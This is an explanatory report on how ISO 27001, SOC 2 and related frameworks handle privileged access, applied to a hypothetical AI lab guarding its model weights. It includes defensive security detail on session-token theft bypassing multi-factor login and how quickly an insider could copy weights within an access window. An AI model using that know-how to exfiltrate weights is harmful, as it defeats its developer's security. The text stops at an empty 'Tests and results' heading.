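# Privileged access in ISO 27001, SOC 2, the CIS Controls and PCI DSS, and what an audit shows about access to model weights

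## Standing administrator access, model weights and the four frameworks

Privileged access means rights beyond those of an ordinary user, such as the power to change a system, give other people access to it, or read any file it holds. Every organisation that runs computers has to give somebody these rights, and ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, the CIS Controls and PCI DSS are four widely used frameworks that deal with how it should do so. Companies that build AI models cite ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports as evidence that they protect their systems.

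An AI developer's most important asset is its model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. A customer or regulator who reads that a developer has passed its audit may want to know how many people there could copy the weights right now, and whose approval they would need first. Whether the audit helps answer those questions depends on the kind of access those people have.

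### Who holds access, and for how long

The *privileged user* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers anyone "authorized (and therefore, trusted) to perform security-relevant functions" that ordinary users may not perform. An engineer who can open every folder in her company's cloud storage has privileged access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Privileged user accounts* entry first covers users who can modify configurations, other accounts' rights or event logs, then adds users with limited rights who can still bypass some of a system's controls. A company that applied only the first part might leave a read-only storage role off its list of privileged accounts, even though read access is enough to steal model weights.

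Standing access is access that an account holds all the time, even when nobody is using it. For example, a database administrator has standing access if his account can read customer records while he is asleep. Microsoft's guide to the Essential Eight, the baseline security measures that the Australian government recommends, advises against standing access for highly privileged roles because attackers often target permanently privileged accounts to stay inside a network.

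The usual alternative is just-in-time elevation, in which engineers have no special rights by default, request them when a task requires them, and lose them automatically after a set time. An engineer repairing a storage fault might get the administrator role at ten o'clock and lose it at noon. Microsoft says it runs Microsoft 365 this way, under a policy it calls "Zero Standing Access". Staff who want to update the service or reach customer data must justify the request and get an authorised manager's approval. Software grants and withdraws the rights, because doing so by hand would not be feasible at that scale.

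The manager's approval is a separate safeguard called two-party authorization, which means nobody gets access until a second person agrees. In the "lockbox" for Power Platform, Microsoft's tools for building business applications, an engineer working on a support case cannot see the customer's data until someone at the customer approves. The engineer then has access for eight hours. A request expires if the customer ignores it for four days. Companies often use the time limit and the second approver together, but either can exist alone. For example, many elevation systems let engineers grant themselves the role by typing a reason, without anyone else's approval.

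An access review is a periodic check that each person still needs the rights they have. For example, every three months the head of the storage team might go through a list of everyone with the administrator role and remove two people who have moved to other work.

### An asset that nobody can recall

A company can cancel stolen card numbers or change a leaked password, but it cannot undo a leak of model weights. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights that drew on interviews with some thirty security and AI specialists, counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Leaks of personal data, such as medical records, are also irreversible, but a single copy of a model's weights contains the whole of what the developer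 paid for. The same study reports training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights, and could then run the model without the developer's usage limits or monitoring.

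In one respect weights are easier to guard than a company's other secrets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, contrast them with research know-how, which sits in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Weights are discrete files. A developer can put them in a few places and decide who may open them, so the list of people with access is short enough to count and to argue about. (None of this applies to models whose developers publish the weights, since a public file has nothing left to protect.)

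### Thirty engineers

An AI lab might keep its weights in cloud storage, where thirty engineers hold a permanent administrator role that lets them read anything stored there. The lab requires multi-factor login (a password plus something like a hardware key), logs every access, and occasionally reviews the list of administrators. Many well-run companies have similar arrangements.

A week has 168 hours, so the thirty accounts together have permission to read the weights for 30 × 168 = 5,040 account-hours a week. Multi-factor login gives limited protection during those hours because it checks the engineer only when she logs in. The service then gives her browser or command-line tool a token, and while the token is valid, it treats whoever presents it as that engineer. Someone who copies the token, for instance through malware on her laptop, can use it without the second factor.

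If the lab abolishes the permanent role and its engineers instead make a total of ten elevations a week, each lasting two hours, exposure falls to 20 account-hours, 1/252 of what it was. This figure measures how long privileged access is available, not the chance of theft. It also leaves out machines, and the servers that answer users' queries have to read the weights around the clock. Microsoft recommends keeping a few emergency "break glass" accounts in case all the normal administrators are locked out. Two of these add 336 account-hours a week, far more than all the elevations together. Their passwords should be locked away, with no open session to steal, and any sign-in should trigger an alarm, so an hour of their access is much less dangerous than an hour of an engineer's working account. Still, a lab that claims to have no standing access at all has probably not counted them.

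The fall from 5,040 to 20 also depends on elevation requiring something that a stolen session does not supply, such as a fresh touch of the hardware key or another person's consent. If engineers can approve their own requests without such a check, a thief holding an engineer's stolen session can elevate at any hour of the week, and most of the reduction disappears. The lab still gains a better chance of catching the thief, provided somebody is watching at the time. Microsoft argues that with temporary privileges an attacker must either wait for a real elevation or start one, and that starting one raises the chance of detection.

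Time limits do even less against a dishonest engineer. RAND noted in 2024 that some frontier models (the most capable of their day) already took up a terabyte or more. At 10 Gbit/s, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, one terabyte copies in a little over 13 minutes, so an engineer could copy it nine times in a two-hour access window. A 10-terabyte model would take slightly longer than the window, but a thief can take less than the whole file. According to the same study, models still perform decently when their weights are cut to 4 bits each. If the lab stores 16 bits per weight, the thief needs only a quarter of the data, and the one-terabyte model copies in under three and a half minutes. No engineer could do useful work in a window short enough to prevent that. Logging doesn't prevent it either, because if an alert takes half an hour to bring a security officer to her desk, the file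 is already gone.

This is why a second approver is needed. An engineer who wants to steal the weights must give a colleague a reason, and the colleague can refuse or ask questions. An outsider using a stolen session must also give a reason. How much protection this gives depends on details that the term "two-party authorization" doesn't specify.

- Ten requests a week are few enough to read. If all thirty engineers needed elevation twice a day, approvers would face 300 a week, and most would start clicking yes.
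- If any of the thirty can approve for any other, a thief with two stolen sessions can approve his own request.
- An administrator who can edit the access rules may be able to switch the approval step off. On the related matter of code that protects the weights, RAND asks for approval by at least two people and calls it critical that nobody can bypass the step.
- The approver agrees to a stated purpose and usually sees nothing of what follows. "Investigating a loading error" is a good reason for access, and 13 minutes later it may turn out to have been a pretext.

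RAND addresses the last and most serious difficulty by requiring approval for each copy of the weights. The third of its five security levels is meant to withstand criminal gangs and insiders. At that level nobody has persistent access, and each authorised copy of the full weights needs the agreement of several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. For daily work, even authorised staff use the weights only through an interface that makes them hard to extract, on a computer cut off from all networks, or by running their own code on a server that releases very little output. As an illustration of that server's limits, RAND suggests one gigabyte of output per researcher per month and a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would then need 83 years to extract a terabyte, and all 50 together would need 20 months. RAND also advises planning as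 if the useful part were a tenth of the full size or less. At a tenth, one researcher would need about eight years and all 50 would need two months.

Some of the specialists RAND consulted thought output limits were extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work. They also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to something like the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's third-level benchmark allows no more than 20 people to make copies, 50 to have direct access on an isolated network and 100 to have output-limited access. The lab with thirty administrators exceeds the copying cap by ten, and their access is permanent. Its controls look more like RAND's second level, which includes multi-factor login, logs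 and the frequent removal of unneeded permissions, and gives the whole relevant development team access. RAND leaves insiders out of that level's threat model, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system protected this way.

### The lag between reviews

The periodic review addresses unneeded access rather than theft. Microsoft gives the standard case, in which someone changes teams or leaves but keeps their old access. If reviews come at a fixed interval and an engineer changes teams on a random date, she keeps the unneeded rights for half the interval on average, and for nearly all of it if she moves the day after a review.

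Under quarterly reviews, unneeded access lasts about six and a half weeks on average and thirteen at most, compared with six and twelve months under yearly reviews. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Restrict administrative privileges* template, at the upper two of its three maturity levels, has organisations disable privileged access after 12 months unless someone revalidates it. In the example lab, an engineer who moves under a yearly review leaves behind an average of 26 × 168 = 4,368 account-hours of unneeded access, nearly as much as the whole team of thirty holds in a week. If six of the thirty move each year, the lab has three such leftover accounts on average under yearly reviews and fewer than one under quarterly reviews.

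Those figures assume that the reviewer catches every leftover right, but a manager with a long list and a deadline may miss some. A missed right stays in place for another full interval. If reviewers catch four out of five each time, the average lag rises from half an interval to three quarters of one.

Reviewing access more often helps, and so does disabling access that goes unused. The same Australian scheme disables privileged access after 45 days without use, which would cut off most departed engineers long before a yearly review. But an intruder who uses a leftover account keeps it active, so the rule would not disable it. The rule also may not cover model weights. In the list of controls that Microsoft reproduces, it applies to privileged access to "systems and applications", while the 12-month rule also names data repositories, which is the natural description of a store of weights.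 The simplest remedy is to withdraw access on the day the personnel department records an engineer's move, and use the review to catch anything that step missed.

### Four kinds of document

Saying that a company "has" one of the four frameworks means something different for each. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for running a security programme, or "management system", and an outside certification body audits the company against it and issues a certificate. For SOC 2, an independent accounting firm examines the company's own controls (its rules, procedures and technical measures) against criteria from the American accountancy profession and reports its opinion. The CIS Controls are safeguards recommended by the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, which a company can adopt voluntarily and use to grade its own progress. PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's data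 security standard, applies to companies through their contracts with card networks and banks. It covers systems that handle card data or could affect the security of that data, so a lab that sells subscriptions by card might comply in full without the assessor ever examining its weight storage.

Whether any of the four frameworks would make the example lab give up its thirty permanent roles depends on their detailed wording. Microsoft's cloud security benchmark, which matches Microsoft's own recommendations to parts of other frameworks, offers a hint. For the recommendation to avoid standing access, it lists a control in NIST's catalogue for US federal systems, but "N/A" for both CIS Controls version 8 and PCI DSS version 3.2.1. The comparison was made by a software vendor and covers older editions of the CIS Controls and PCI DSS.

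## ISO/IEC 27001: privileged access rights and how certification checks them

A lab with thirty permanent storage administrators can pass an ISO 27001 audit because the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) puts its requirements and its advice in separate documents. Certification bodies audit companies against the requirements in ISO/IEC 27001:2022. ISO/IEC 27002:2022 gives advice on how to carry out those requirements, and companies cannot be certified against it.

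Neither document is free. Standards Australia's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), an identical copy of 27002, costs 230.54 Australian dollars. India has adopted both texts unchanged, 27001 as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2023) and 27002 as its *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022).

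Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 controls. The one on privileged access, control 8.2, is a single sentence: "The allocation and use of privileged access rights shall be restricted and managed." It sets no maximum number of administrators, time limit or review interval, and it does not require a second approver. A company that gives privileged access to thirty of its thousand staff and records who approved each one has restricted and managed that access in the ordinary sense of the words.

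The same sentence appears in 27002 with "should" in place of "shall", followed by about a page of guidance. The verb determines what an auditor can enforce. The introduction to ISO/IEC 27006-1, ISO's rulebook for certification bodies, explains that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility (ISO, 2024).

### The guidance on control 8.2, point by point

The guidance lists twelve points, lettered a) to l), that companies "should" consider. A company that considers a point and decides against it has therefore followed the guidance.

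Point a) is to identify which users need privileged rights on each operating system, database or application. Point b) is to allocate the rights "as needed and on an event-by-event basis", which the text in brackets explains as giving them only to competent people, according to the minimum their role requires. The quoted phrase suggests just-in-time elevation, but the bracketed text doesn't specify when people lose the rights. A storage team could therefore cite the bracketed text to defend a permanent role, while a strict auditor could cite the quoted phrase against it.

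Under point c), the company decides who can approve privileged rights, withholds them until the approval is complete and records every privilege it allocates. This is a limited form of two-party authorization, because a manager approves the engineer's role once, perhaps in the week she joins the team, and nobody has to approve her opening the weights two years later.

Under point d), the company should define and implement "requirements for expiry". It sets no duration, so a role that expires after two hours and one that expires after twelve months unless a manager renews it both fit the wording.

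Several points concern the accounts themselves:

- Administrators should know when they are working with privileged rights, for example because they use a separate identity or a different screen layout (point e).
- The company should avoid generic accounts such as "root" (point h) and should not let several people share one privileged identity (point k).
- Administrators should use the privileged identity only for administrative work and read email and browse the web from an ordinary account (point l).

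Each of the thirty engineers would then have two accounts. A log entry would identify one person, and malware that arrived by email would run in a session that cannot read the weights.

Under point f), login requirements for privileged rights "can be higher" than for normal ones, and a fresh login or an extra factor "can be necessary" before privileged work. This check would stop a thief who has only a stolen session, but ISO describes it with "can", its weakest verb. Point j) is to log all privileged access. Point g) is to review privileged users regularly, and after any organisational change, to see whether their duties and competence still qualify them.

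Point i) is the most relevant to the example lab. Under it, a company should consider granting temporary privileged access only for the time needed to carry out approved changes or activities, "rather than permanently granting privileged access rights". If auditors could enforce that, the lab would have to give up its thirty permanent roles or justify them very well. It might argue that daily research on the weights differs from the examples given, maintenance and critical changes, which have a clear start and end. ISO calls temporary access of this kind a "break glass" procedure. Microsoft uses the same term for emergency accounts that always have access, which is nearly the opposite, so a customer who sees it in a supplier's policy should ask which meaning applies.

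ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, lists the time-window advice among the points that the 2013 edition did not make explicitly. (Its list is not wholly reliable. It also has the 2022 edition no longer explicitly asking for a separate administrator identity, which point l) contradicts.)

The guidance for control 8.3, which covers restricting access to information, suits model weights even better. A company should consider "dynamic access management" for sensitive, high-value information if it needs close control over who can open it, when and how. The suggested measures include access limited to a set time frame, encryption, a record of each use and alerts on attempted misuse. The company again decides for itself whether it needs such control.

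### Control 5.18 and the missing interval

Control 5.18 covers all access rights. Under its binding text in 27001, a company must provision, review, modify and remove them "in accordance with the organization's topic-specific policy on and rules for access control". The text sets no review interval, and the 27002 guidance recommends only "regular reviews", which should cover people who have changed jobs and the authorisations for privileged rights.

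According to ISMS.online's *Ensuring Secure Access*, the 2013 guidance advised reviewing privileged rights more often than other rights, and the 2022 edition dropped that advice. The consultancy High Table recommends reviewing all privileged rights at least quarterly, but an auditor can hold a company to that interval only if the company has written it into its own policy.

The most useful advice in 5.18 is to review a person's access rights, and adjust or remove them, before she changes jobs or leaves, whatever the company's regular review interval. The company should consider who initiated the move and how valuable the assets are that she can reach.

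### One control from risk assessment to certificate

A company uses Annex A as a checklist after it has assessed its own risks. Under control 8.2, which covers privileged access rights, the company decides much of the outcome for itself.

The lab first sets its criteria, including the level of risk it will accept. It then lists the risks to the information in scope, names an owner for each, and estimates how bad the consequences would be and how likely they are. ISO prescribes no scale, but suppose the lab scores both from 1 to 5, multiplies them and accepts any result up to 8. For "an intruder steals a storage engineer's session and copies the weights", it might put the consequence at 5 and the likelihood at 2. The score is 10, so it has to act. It decides that multi-factor login and logging lower the likelihood to 1, which brings the score down to 5, and accepts the risk. Had it kept the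 likelihood at 2, it would have needed a stronger control, such as just-in-time elevation. So one point in the likelihood estimate decides whether the thirty permanent roles stay. A note to ISO's definition of a control warns that controls may not always have the effect a company assumes. Multi-factor login, for example, may not stop an intruder who steals a session after the engineer has logged in.

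In the next step, risk treatment, the company decides which controls it needs and compares them with Annex A to make sure it hasn't missed any. The 2013 edition called Annex A "a comprehensive list", while the 2022 edition calls it a list of "possible" controls, according to the American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*.

The result is the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the company considers necessary, the reason for each, whether the company has implemented it, and the reason for leaving out any Annex A control. A firm that outsources no software development can exclude control 8.30, on outsourced development, in one sentence. A lab with administrators could hardly justify excluding 8.2, so its row might read "Included; theft of model weights; implemented". The lab need not include how it restricts privileged access,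 or that thirty people have it all the time. The risk owner then approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk. This approval is the closest the process comes to a named person agreeing to the thirty roles.

The lab must also audit itself at planned intervals. The auditors may be its own staff, but the lab must be able to show that they are impartial. They check whether the lab meets the standard and follows its own rules, and senior management reviews the results.

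The outside certification body carries out its initial audit only after this, in two stages. Stage 1 is mostly a document review. The auditor reads the scope, the risk assessment, the Statement of Applicability and the internal audit results, and judges whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 the auditor checks whether the company does what its documents describe. For control 8.2, the auditor might ask for the list of storage administrators, pick some names and ask for the approval record and latest review for each. If the company passes, it receives a three-year certificate, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires.

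The auditor partly decides how closely to check privileged access. Advisera's *ISO 27001 control 8.2 Privileged access rights*, a guide for companies preparing for certification, says an auditor might look for evidence that rights beyond those of regular users are "restricted and controlled", which only restates the control. Annex E of 27006-1 offers more detailed help. The contents page of a late draft, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2023), lists headings for "system testing", "visual inspection" and possible evidence that a control works. But ISO classes this annex as informative, meaning it contains guidance and no requirements.

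Sampling also limits what the auditor finds. Suppose two of the thirty administrators moved to other teams months ago and still have the role. If she picks five names at random, she has about a 69 per cent chance of missing both. If she compares all thirty names with the personnel department's current list, she finds both in a few minutes.

### How long the auditors have

ISO/IEC 27006-1 also governs the length of the audit. UKAS, which accredits certification companies in the United Kingdom, gave them until 31 July 2025 to move to the current edition and ended the old edition's validity on 31 March 2026 (*Transition to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024*, 2024). The standard costs 196 Swiss francs, according to ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2024), and ISO's free preview stops after the definitions. Readers who have not bought it know the audit-time rules mainly from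 accreditation bodies and firms that quote them.

The length of the audit depends mainly on the number of people in scope. IT Governance's *Typical ISO 27001 certification costs* reproduces the table from the older edition, in which a company with 876 to 1,175 people needs an initial audit of 18.5 days. The certification body may shorten this to no less than 12.9 days. For two smaller company sizes, ISMS Directory, a weaker source, gives the same day counts under the 2024 edition as the older table does, so ISO probably kept the table.

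The 2024 edition changed how certification bodies count a company's people. Freelancers and other non-employees now count, according to *New Requirements of ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* by usd, a German security firm. Another rule, quoted in European Accreditation's *Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024, determination of initial number of persons*, can lower the count. A certification body may count people who do identical work as the square root of their number, rounded up. If 400 of a company's 1,000 people answer customer queries, they count as 20, and the company as 620.

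According to the certification body Schellman, each surveillance audit takes about a third as long as the initial audit, and recertification takes about two thirds as long.

| Audit | 1,000 people, all counted | 1,000 people, 400 doing identical work |
|---|---|---|
| Initial (stages 1 and 2) | 18.5 days | 16.5 days |
| Each yearly surveillance audit | about 6 days | 5.5 days |
| Recertification | about 12 days | 11 days |

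At eight hours a day, 18.5 days is 148 hours, or about an hour and a half for each of the 93 controls. That leaves no time for the rest of the standard or for writing the report. In a surveillance year, the same division gives about half an hour per control. Auditors don't divide their time evenly, and a good one would give privileged access far more than half an hour. But control 8.2 applies to every system in scope, and the weight storage may be one of dozens.

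Headcount is also a poor measure of what a company has to lose. A thousand-person AI lab and a thousand-person payroll processor start from the same 18.5 audit days, although the certification body can then adjust the figure within limits. The square-root rule could count thirty storage administrators with identical jobs as six people, but it ties the reduction to the risk of the work, so a careful certification body would refuse the reduction for them.

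### What the public sees

A certificate shows that the company's management system conforms to the standard. It typically names the company, the certification body, the edition of the standard and the expiry date, and has a scope statement of a sentence or two. The IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, also requires certificates for companies with few or no physical sites to state that the company works remotely (IAF, 2024).

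An outsider should read the scope statement most carefully. The company sets the scope itself and can include the whole organisation or a single function. A scope of "Development and operation of the company's commercial API" would cover the servers that answer customers' queries, but might not cover the research cluster where engineers keep other copies of the same weights. The company must consider how activities inside the scope depend on those outside it, and an auditor can question a scope that makes no sense, but the certificate will not list the places where weights are stored.

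ISO27001security, a reference site on the standards, counts fourteen items of documentation that certification explicitly requires. Of the main ones, only the information security policy has to be available to interested parties, "as appropriate". The company can keep the risk assessment, the treatment plan, the signed acceptance of risk and the Statement of Applicability private. The certification body sends its findings to the company, not to the company's customers. A certificate issued after an audit with no findings therefore looks the same as one issued after the company promised to fix problems the audit found. A SOC 2 Type 2 report, by contrast, lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions, though only permitted readers can see it.

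Certificates usually cite the version of the Statement of Applicability they are based on. A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for that version under a confidentiality agreement. Without it, the customer can't tell whether the company grants privileged access for an hour at a time or a year at a time.

### The thirty engineers under audit

The lab with thirty permanent administrators would probably pass with these documents:

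- an access-control policy stating that storage engineers hold the administrator role for as long as they belong to the storage team, and that their manager reviews the list "periodically"
- a dated approval for each of the thirty and a record of the latest review
- a risk assessment that includes theft of the weights and scores it, after multi-factor login and logging, below the acceptance line
- the risk owner's signed acceptance of what remains
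- a Statement of Applicability that marks 8.2 and 5.18 as included and implemented.

The auditor might think thirty permanent roles are a bad idea and could record that as a suggestion. She can raise a nonconformity, the formal finding that a company has failed to meet a requirement, only by citing a "shall" in ISO 27001 or a rule the company made for itself, and point i) of the 27002 guidance is neither.

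She could, however, find the lab at fault in other ways. If the policy promises quarterly reviews and the last one took place nine months ago, the lab has broken control 5.18. It has also broken that control if the policy tells managers to remove the role from engineers who change teams, because the two who moved still have it. Three administrators without an approval on file would suggest that nobody manages the allocation. If the weight storage is in scope but the weights appear in neither the risk assessment nor the inventory of assets, the failure is more serious, because every later decision depends on that assessment. And if the policy gives the role to every engineer in the company, she could argue that it does not restrict access at all, but she would have to be willing to defend that reading of "restricted" to a paying client.

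Most of these findings would be minor nonconformities. The certification body can issue the certificate once it accepts the company's plan to correct them, but for a major nonconformity it must first verify the correction.

A lab that promises quarterly reviews and carries out two in a year fails, while one that promises "periodic" reviews and carries out one passes. A compliance manager who wants an audit with few findings therefore has a reason to write a vague policy. Good auditors ask what "periodic" means and why, but they have little in the standard's text to support a challenge.

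### Should ISO set an interval?

ISO intends 27001 for organisations of every type and size, and no single interval for reviewing privileged access would suit them all. In a twelve-person design studio with one administrator, a compulsory quarterly review would only confirm that the administrator still works there. Three months is far too long for a store of model weights, and if ISO set that interval, everyone might aim for it. A lab with no standing access would have almost nothing to review, but it would still have to document reviews of a problem it had already removed.

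Fixed intervals can also stay in force after the reasoning behind them is out of date. Many companies used to make staff change passwords every few months. The password guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards text of 27002 now warns that frequent changes can be a problem, because people forget the new passwords, write them down or choose unsafe ones. If ISO had required a password change every ninety days, auditors would have kept enforcing it until the next edition.

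These are good reasons for ISO not to set one interval for every company. They are weaker reasons against setting a maximum, such as the twelve-month limit in the Australian template, which would require one short meeting a year at the design studio and let the lab set a much shorter interval. They also don't justify keeping a company's own interval private. If certificates had to state the interval, or the longest time anyone may hold privileged access without renewal, companies could still choose their own limits and customers could compare them.

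The company also chooses how much risk is acceptable, though it doesn't bear all of that risk. If someone steals a lab's weights, the lab loses its investment, but other people may suffer from what the thief does with the model. ISO 27001 requires a company to determine which interested parties are relevant and what they require, but lets it decide which of those requirements its management system will address. A conscientious lab can include harm to strangers in its risk assessment, but a lab that counts only its own losses can get a certificate that looks the same.

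### Writing no standing access into the audit

A company that wants auditors to check for standing access can make them do it. Two notes to the risk-treatment clause in the Bureau of Indian Standards text of 27001 allow it to design its own controls or take them from any source, and to add them to those in Annex A. A lab might add this one:

*No person's account has standing permission to read model weights. A second person from another team approves each elevation, which ends automatically within two hours. Two sealed emergency accounts are exempt, and any sign-in to either alerts the security team.*

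The lab links the control to the risk of a stolen session, lists it as necessary in the Statement of Applicability and marks it as implemented. From then on, a permanent role breaches the lab's own requirements. Internal auditors must check the lab against those requirements, so they have to look for permanent roles. The outside auditor can watch an engineer export the list of role assignments from the storage service, and one permanent entry for a human account is a nonconformity. She can also take ten elevations from the log and match each to an approval.

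The control has to be worded so that an auditor can test it. A lab with thirty administrators could pass "The company minimises standing access to sensitive assets" by saying that it used to have forty. The control above covers people but not the service accounts that load weights onto servers, which need their own rule. Its literal wording also leaves out an administrator who cannot read the weights but can change who may read them, so the lab should extend the control to anyone with that power.

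If a lab borrows its wording from a published source, such as RAND's security levels, the certificate does not show that the lab conforms to that source as a whole. *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification*, from CQI, the British institute for quality professionals, notes that a certificate may refer to outside sets of controls but must not imply conformity to them.

The lab can also delay or remove a control it has added. It can list the control in its Statement of Applicability as planned but not yet implemented. A year after certification, it can reassess the risk, decide that thirty permanent roles are acceptable after all, and issue a new version of the statement without the control. The certificate stays valid if the rest of the system is in order. A customer might notice the new version number, but not what had changed.

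A customer who wants firmer assurance can put the control in the contract. The 27002 guidance on supplier agreements suggests terms including a right to audit the supplier's controls and a duty on the supplier to report periodically on whether they work. The lab could still drop the control from its Statement of Applicability, but that would breach the contract.

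## SOC 2: the company's own access controls and how an auditor tests them

A SOC 2 examination ends in a report rather than the certificate that an ISO 27001 audit produces. In the report, an accounting firm judges whether the controls the company wrote for itself meet the Trust Services Criteria, a list of general goals published by the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants.

The lab with thirty permanent storage administrators would first choose which system the auditor should examine. It would then write down its controls for that system, such as "A manager approves new access before the IT team grants it", and match each one to the criteria. The auditor judges whether the controls are good enough to meet the criteria and, in the fuller type of report, whether staff followed them. Colby (2023) notes in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that the criteria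 do not define the controls. A lab that grants access for two hours and one that grants it for years can therefore both receive a favourable opinion.

SOC 2 has no pass mark, although companies often say they have "passed" it. An unqualified, or "clean", opinion means the auditor is satisfied. A qualified opinion means she is satisfied except for a stated problem, and an adverse opinion means the problems are too widespread for a qualified one. She can also decline to give an opinion if she cannot get enough evidence.

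### CC6.1, CC6.2 and CC6.3

Three of the criteria cover most of what SOC 2 has on access to systems and data. In AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), they come to the following:

- CC6.1: The company uses software and system design to control access to the information it protects.
- CC6.2: The company authorises new users before it gives them credentials such as passwords, and removes the credentials when the authorisation ends.
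- CC6.3: The company grants, changes and removes access according to roles, responsibilities or the design of the system, "giving consideration to the concepts of least privilege and segregation of duties".

Least privilege means that each person has only the rights their work requires. Segregation of duties means splitting a sensitive task so that nobody can do all of it alone. For example, the engineer who requests access to the weights cannot also approve the request. Both ideas are reasons not to have thirty permanent roles, but CC6.3 requires the lab only to consider them, which it could document in a memo.

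For each criterion, the AICPA lists points of focus, which describe what a company might consider. One under CC6.1 covers restricting access to a range of assets that includes "administrative authorities", the closest reference to privileged access in the three criteria. Under CC6.2 and CC6.3, the company removes access that a person no longer needs and reviews credentials, roles and access rules "on a periodic basis".

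The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but not the criteria, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022). The new wording encourages companies to consider every type of access, including access by contractors, suppliers and service accounts, which software uses to log in to other software. This improves the guidance for model weights, because the lab's servers read them through service accounts.

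The revision added no deadlines, and no point of focus under the three criteria gives a number of days or months between reviews or requires rights to expire. Cloudaware's *CC6.3-4 Reviews Access Roles and Rules*, a software vendor's copy of the revised point on reviews, still has "on a periodic basis". Cloudaware's *CC6.2-3 Prevents the Use of Credentials When No Longer Valid* gives a revised point under CC6.2, which calls for disabling or destroying credentials once they stop being valid. The company decides when that is, and a permanent role stays valid until somebody withdraws it.

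Companies do not have to follow the points of focus. The AICPA says that using the criteria "does not require an assessment of whether each point of focus is addressed", and a company may adapt a point or replace it. EY says companies should still consider whether the new points apply to them. A lab that never reviewed access would not fail automatically, but it would have to convince the auditor that it had another way of finding rights that people no longer need.

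### What the lab has promised its customers

The three criteria also do not specify what the controls are for. CC6.1 and CC6.3 both end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", and the AICPA explains that in a SOC 2 examination these objectives come from the company's commitments to its customers and the system requirements that follow from them. Most customers of an AI lab want their own prompts and files kept private, and a thief could copy the weights without touching any of that data.

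A lab could therefore define its system as the service it sells, promise to protect customer data, keep that promise and receive a clean opinion, even if thirty people could copy the model weights at any time. An auditor might object, with good reason, that the weights belong in the inventory of protected assets because the service cannot run without them, but she would be disputing the lab's description of its own system.

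A lab can bring its model weights into the scope of its SOC 2 report. The AICPA counts public statements among a company's commitments, so a lab that tells its customers publicly how it guards the weights may have given the auditor a commitment to test. Every SOC 2 report on security uses the common criteria, which include CC6.1 to CC6.3, and the lab can add any of four more categories: availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The AICPA's definition of confidential information includes trade secrets and intellectual property, which describes model weights well. Customers can see in the auditor's opinion which categories the lab chose.

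### One date or several months

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, and it includes the auditor's tests and their results. If the lab removed its thirty permanent roles on 29 June, received a Type 1 report dated 30 June and restored the roles on 1 July, the report would still be accurate. An auditor preparing a Type 2 report for the whole year would have a good chance of discovering the permanent roles if she checked more than one day.

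A company's first Type 2 report often covers only three months. A quarterly access review would happen once in that time, and a yearly review might not happen at all.

Companies can also get a SOC 3 report, which they can hand out freely. According to the AICPA, it contains the auditor's opinion on whether the controls worked but no detailed description of the tests or results. Readers therefore cannot see which access controls the auditor tested, or how.

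### Inside a Type 2 report

ANS Group, a British cloud-hosting company, has published a full SOC 2 report, *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), on its website. The 145-page report covers 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025 and contains the opinion of A-LIGN Assurance, an American audit firm. ANS is not an AI lab, but a lab's report would have the same parts.

The report opens with management's assertion, in which ANS's general manager for security confirms, to the best of her knowledge, that the description of the system is accurate, that the controls were suitably designed, and that they operated effectively all year. The auditor's opinion follows, in which A-LIGN agrees with all three claims "in all material respects", which leaves room for small errors. A-LIGN also warns that staff can make mistakes or get round controls, and that controls which worked last year may not work next year. It signed on 13 October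 2025, ten and a half weeks after the period ended, so the report didn't cover the most recent weeks even when it was new.

The company writes the next part, the system description. In it, ANS describes its services, staff, risk assessment and the boundaries of the examination, which covers its managed services as run from Manchester. The auditor notes that a description is meant to serve the common needs of many readers and may leave out things that matter to one of them. For example, a company might not state how many people can read a particular store of data.

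#### Suppliers and customers

ANS runs some of its services on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It used the carve-out method, so the auditor did not examine Azure's controls. The *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) explains that a company can instead use the inclusive method, which brings a supplier's controls into the examination. But Microsoft is unlikely to open its data centres to a small company's auditor.

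When a SOC 2 report carves out a supplier, it lists only the controls the company assumes that supplier has. ANS lists five such controls for Azure, all for the data-centre buildings: guards, badge readers, visitor check-in, entry procedures and a quarterly review of who may go in. None covers Azure staff who might reach stored data over the network. If a lab keeps its weights in a rented cloud and carves out the cloud company, a customer would need the cloud company's own SOC 2 report to learn about staff with that kind of access, and that report may carve out other suppliers.

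The report also lists seven things customers must do for the controls to work, such as telling ANS immediately about compromised accounts, and the auditor did not check those either.

#### Tests and results

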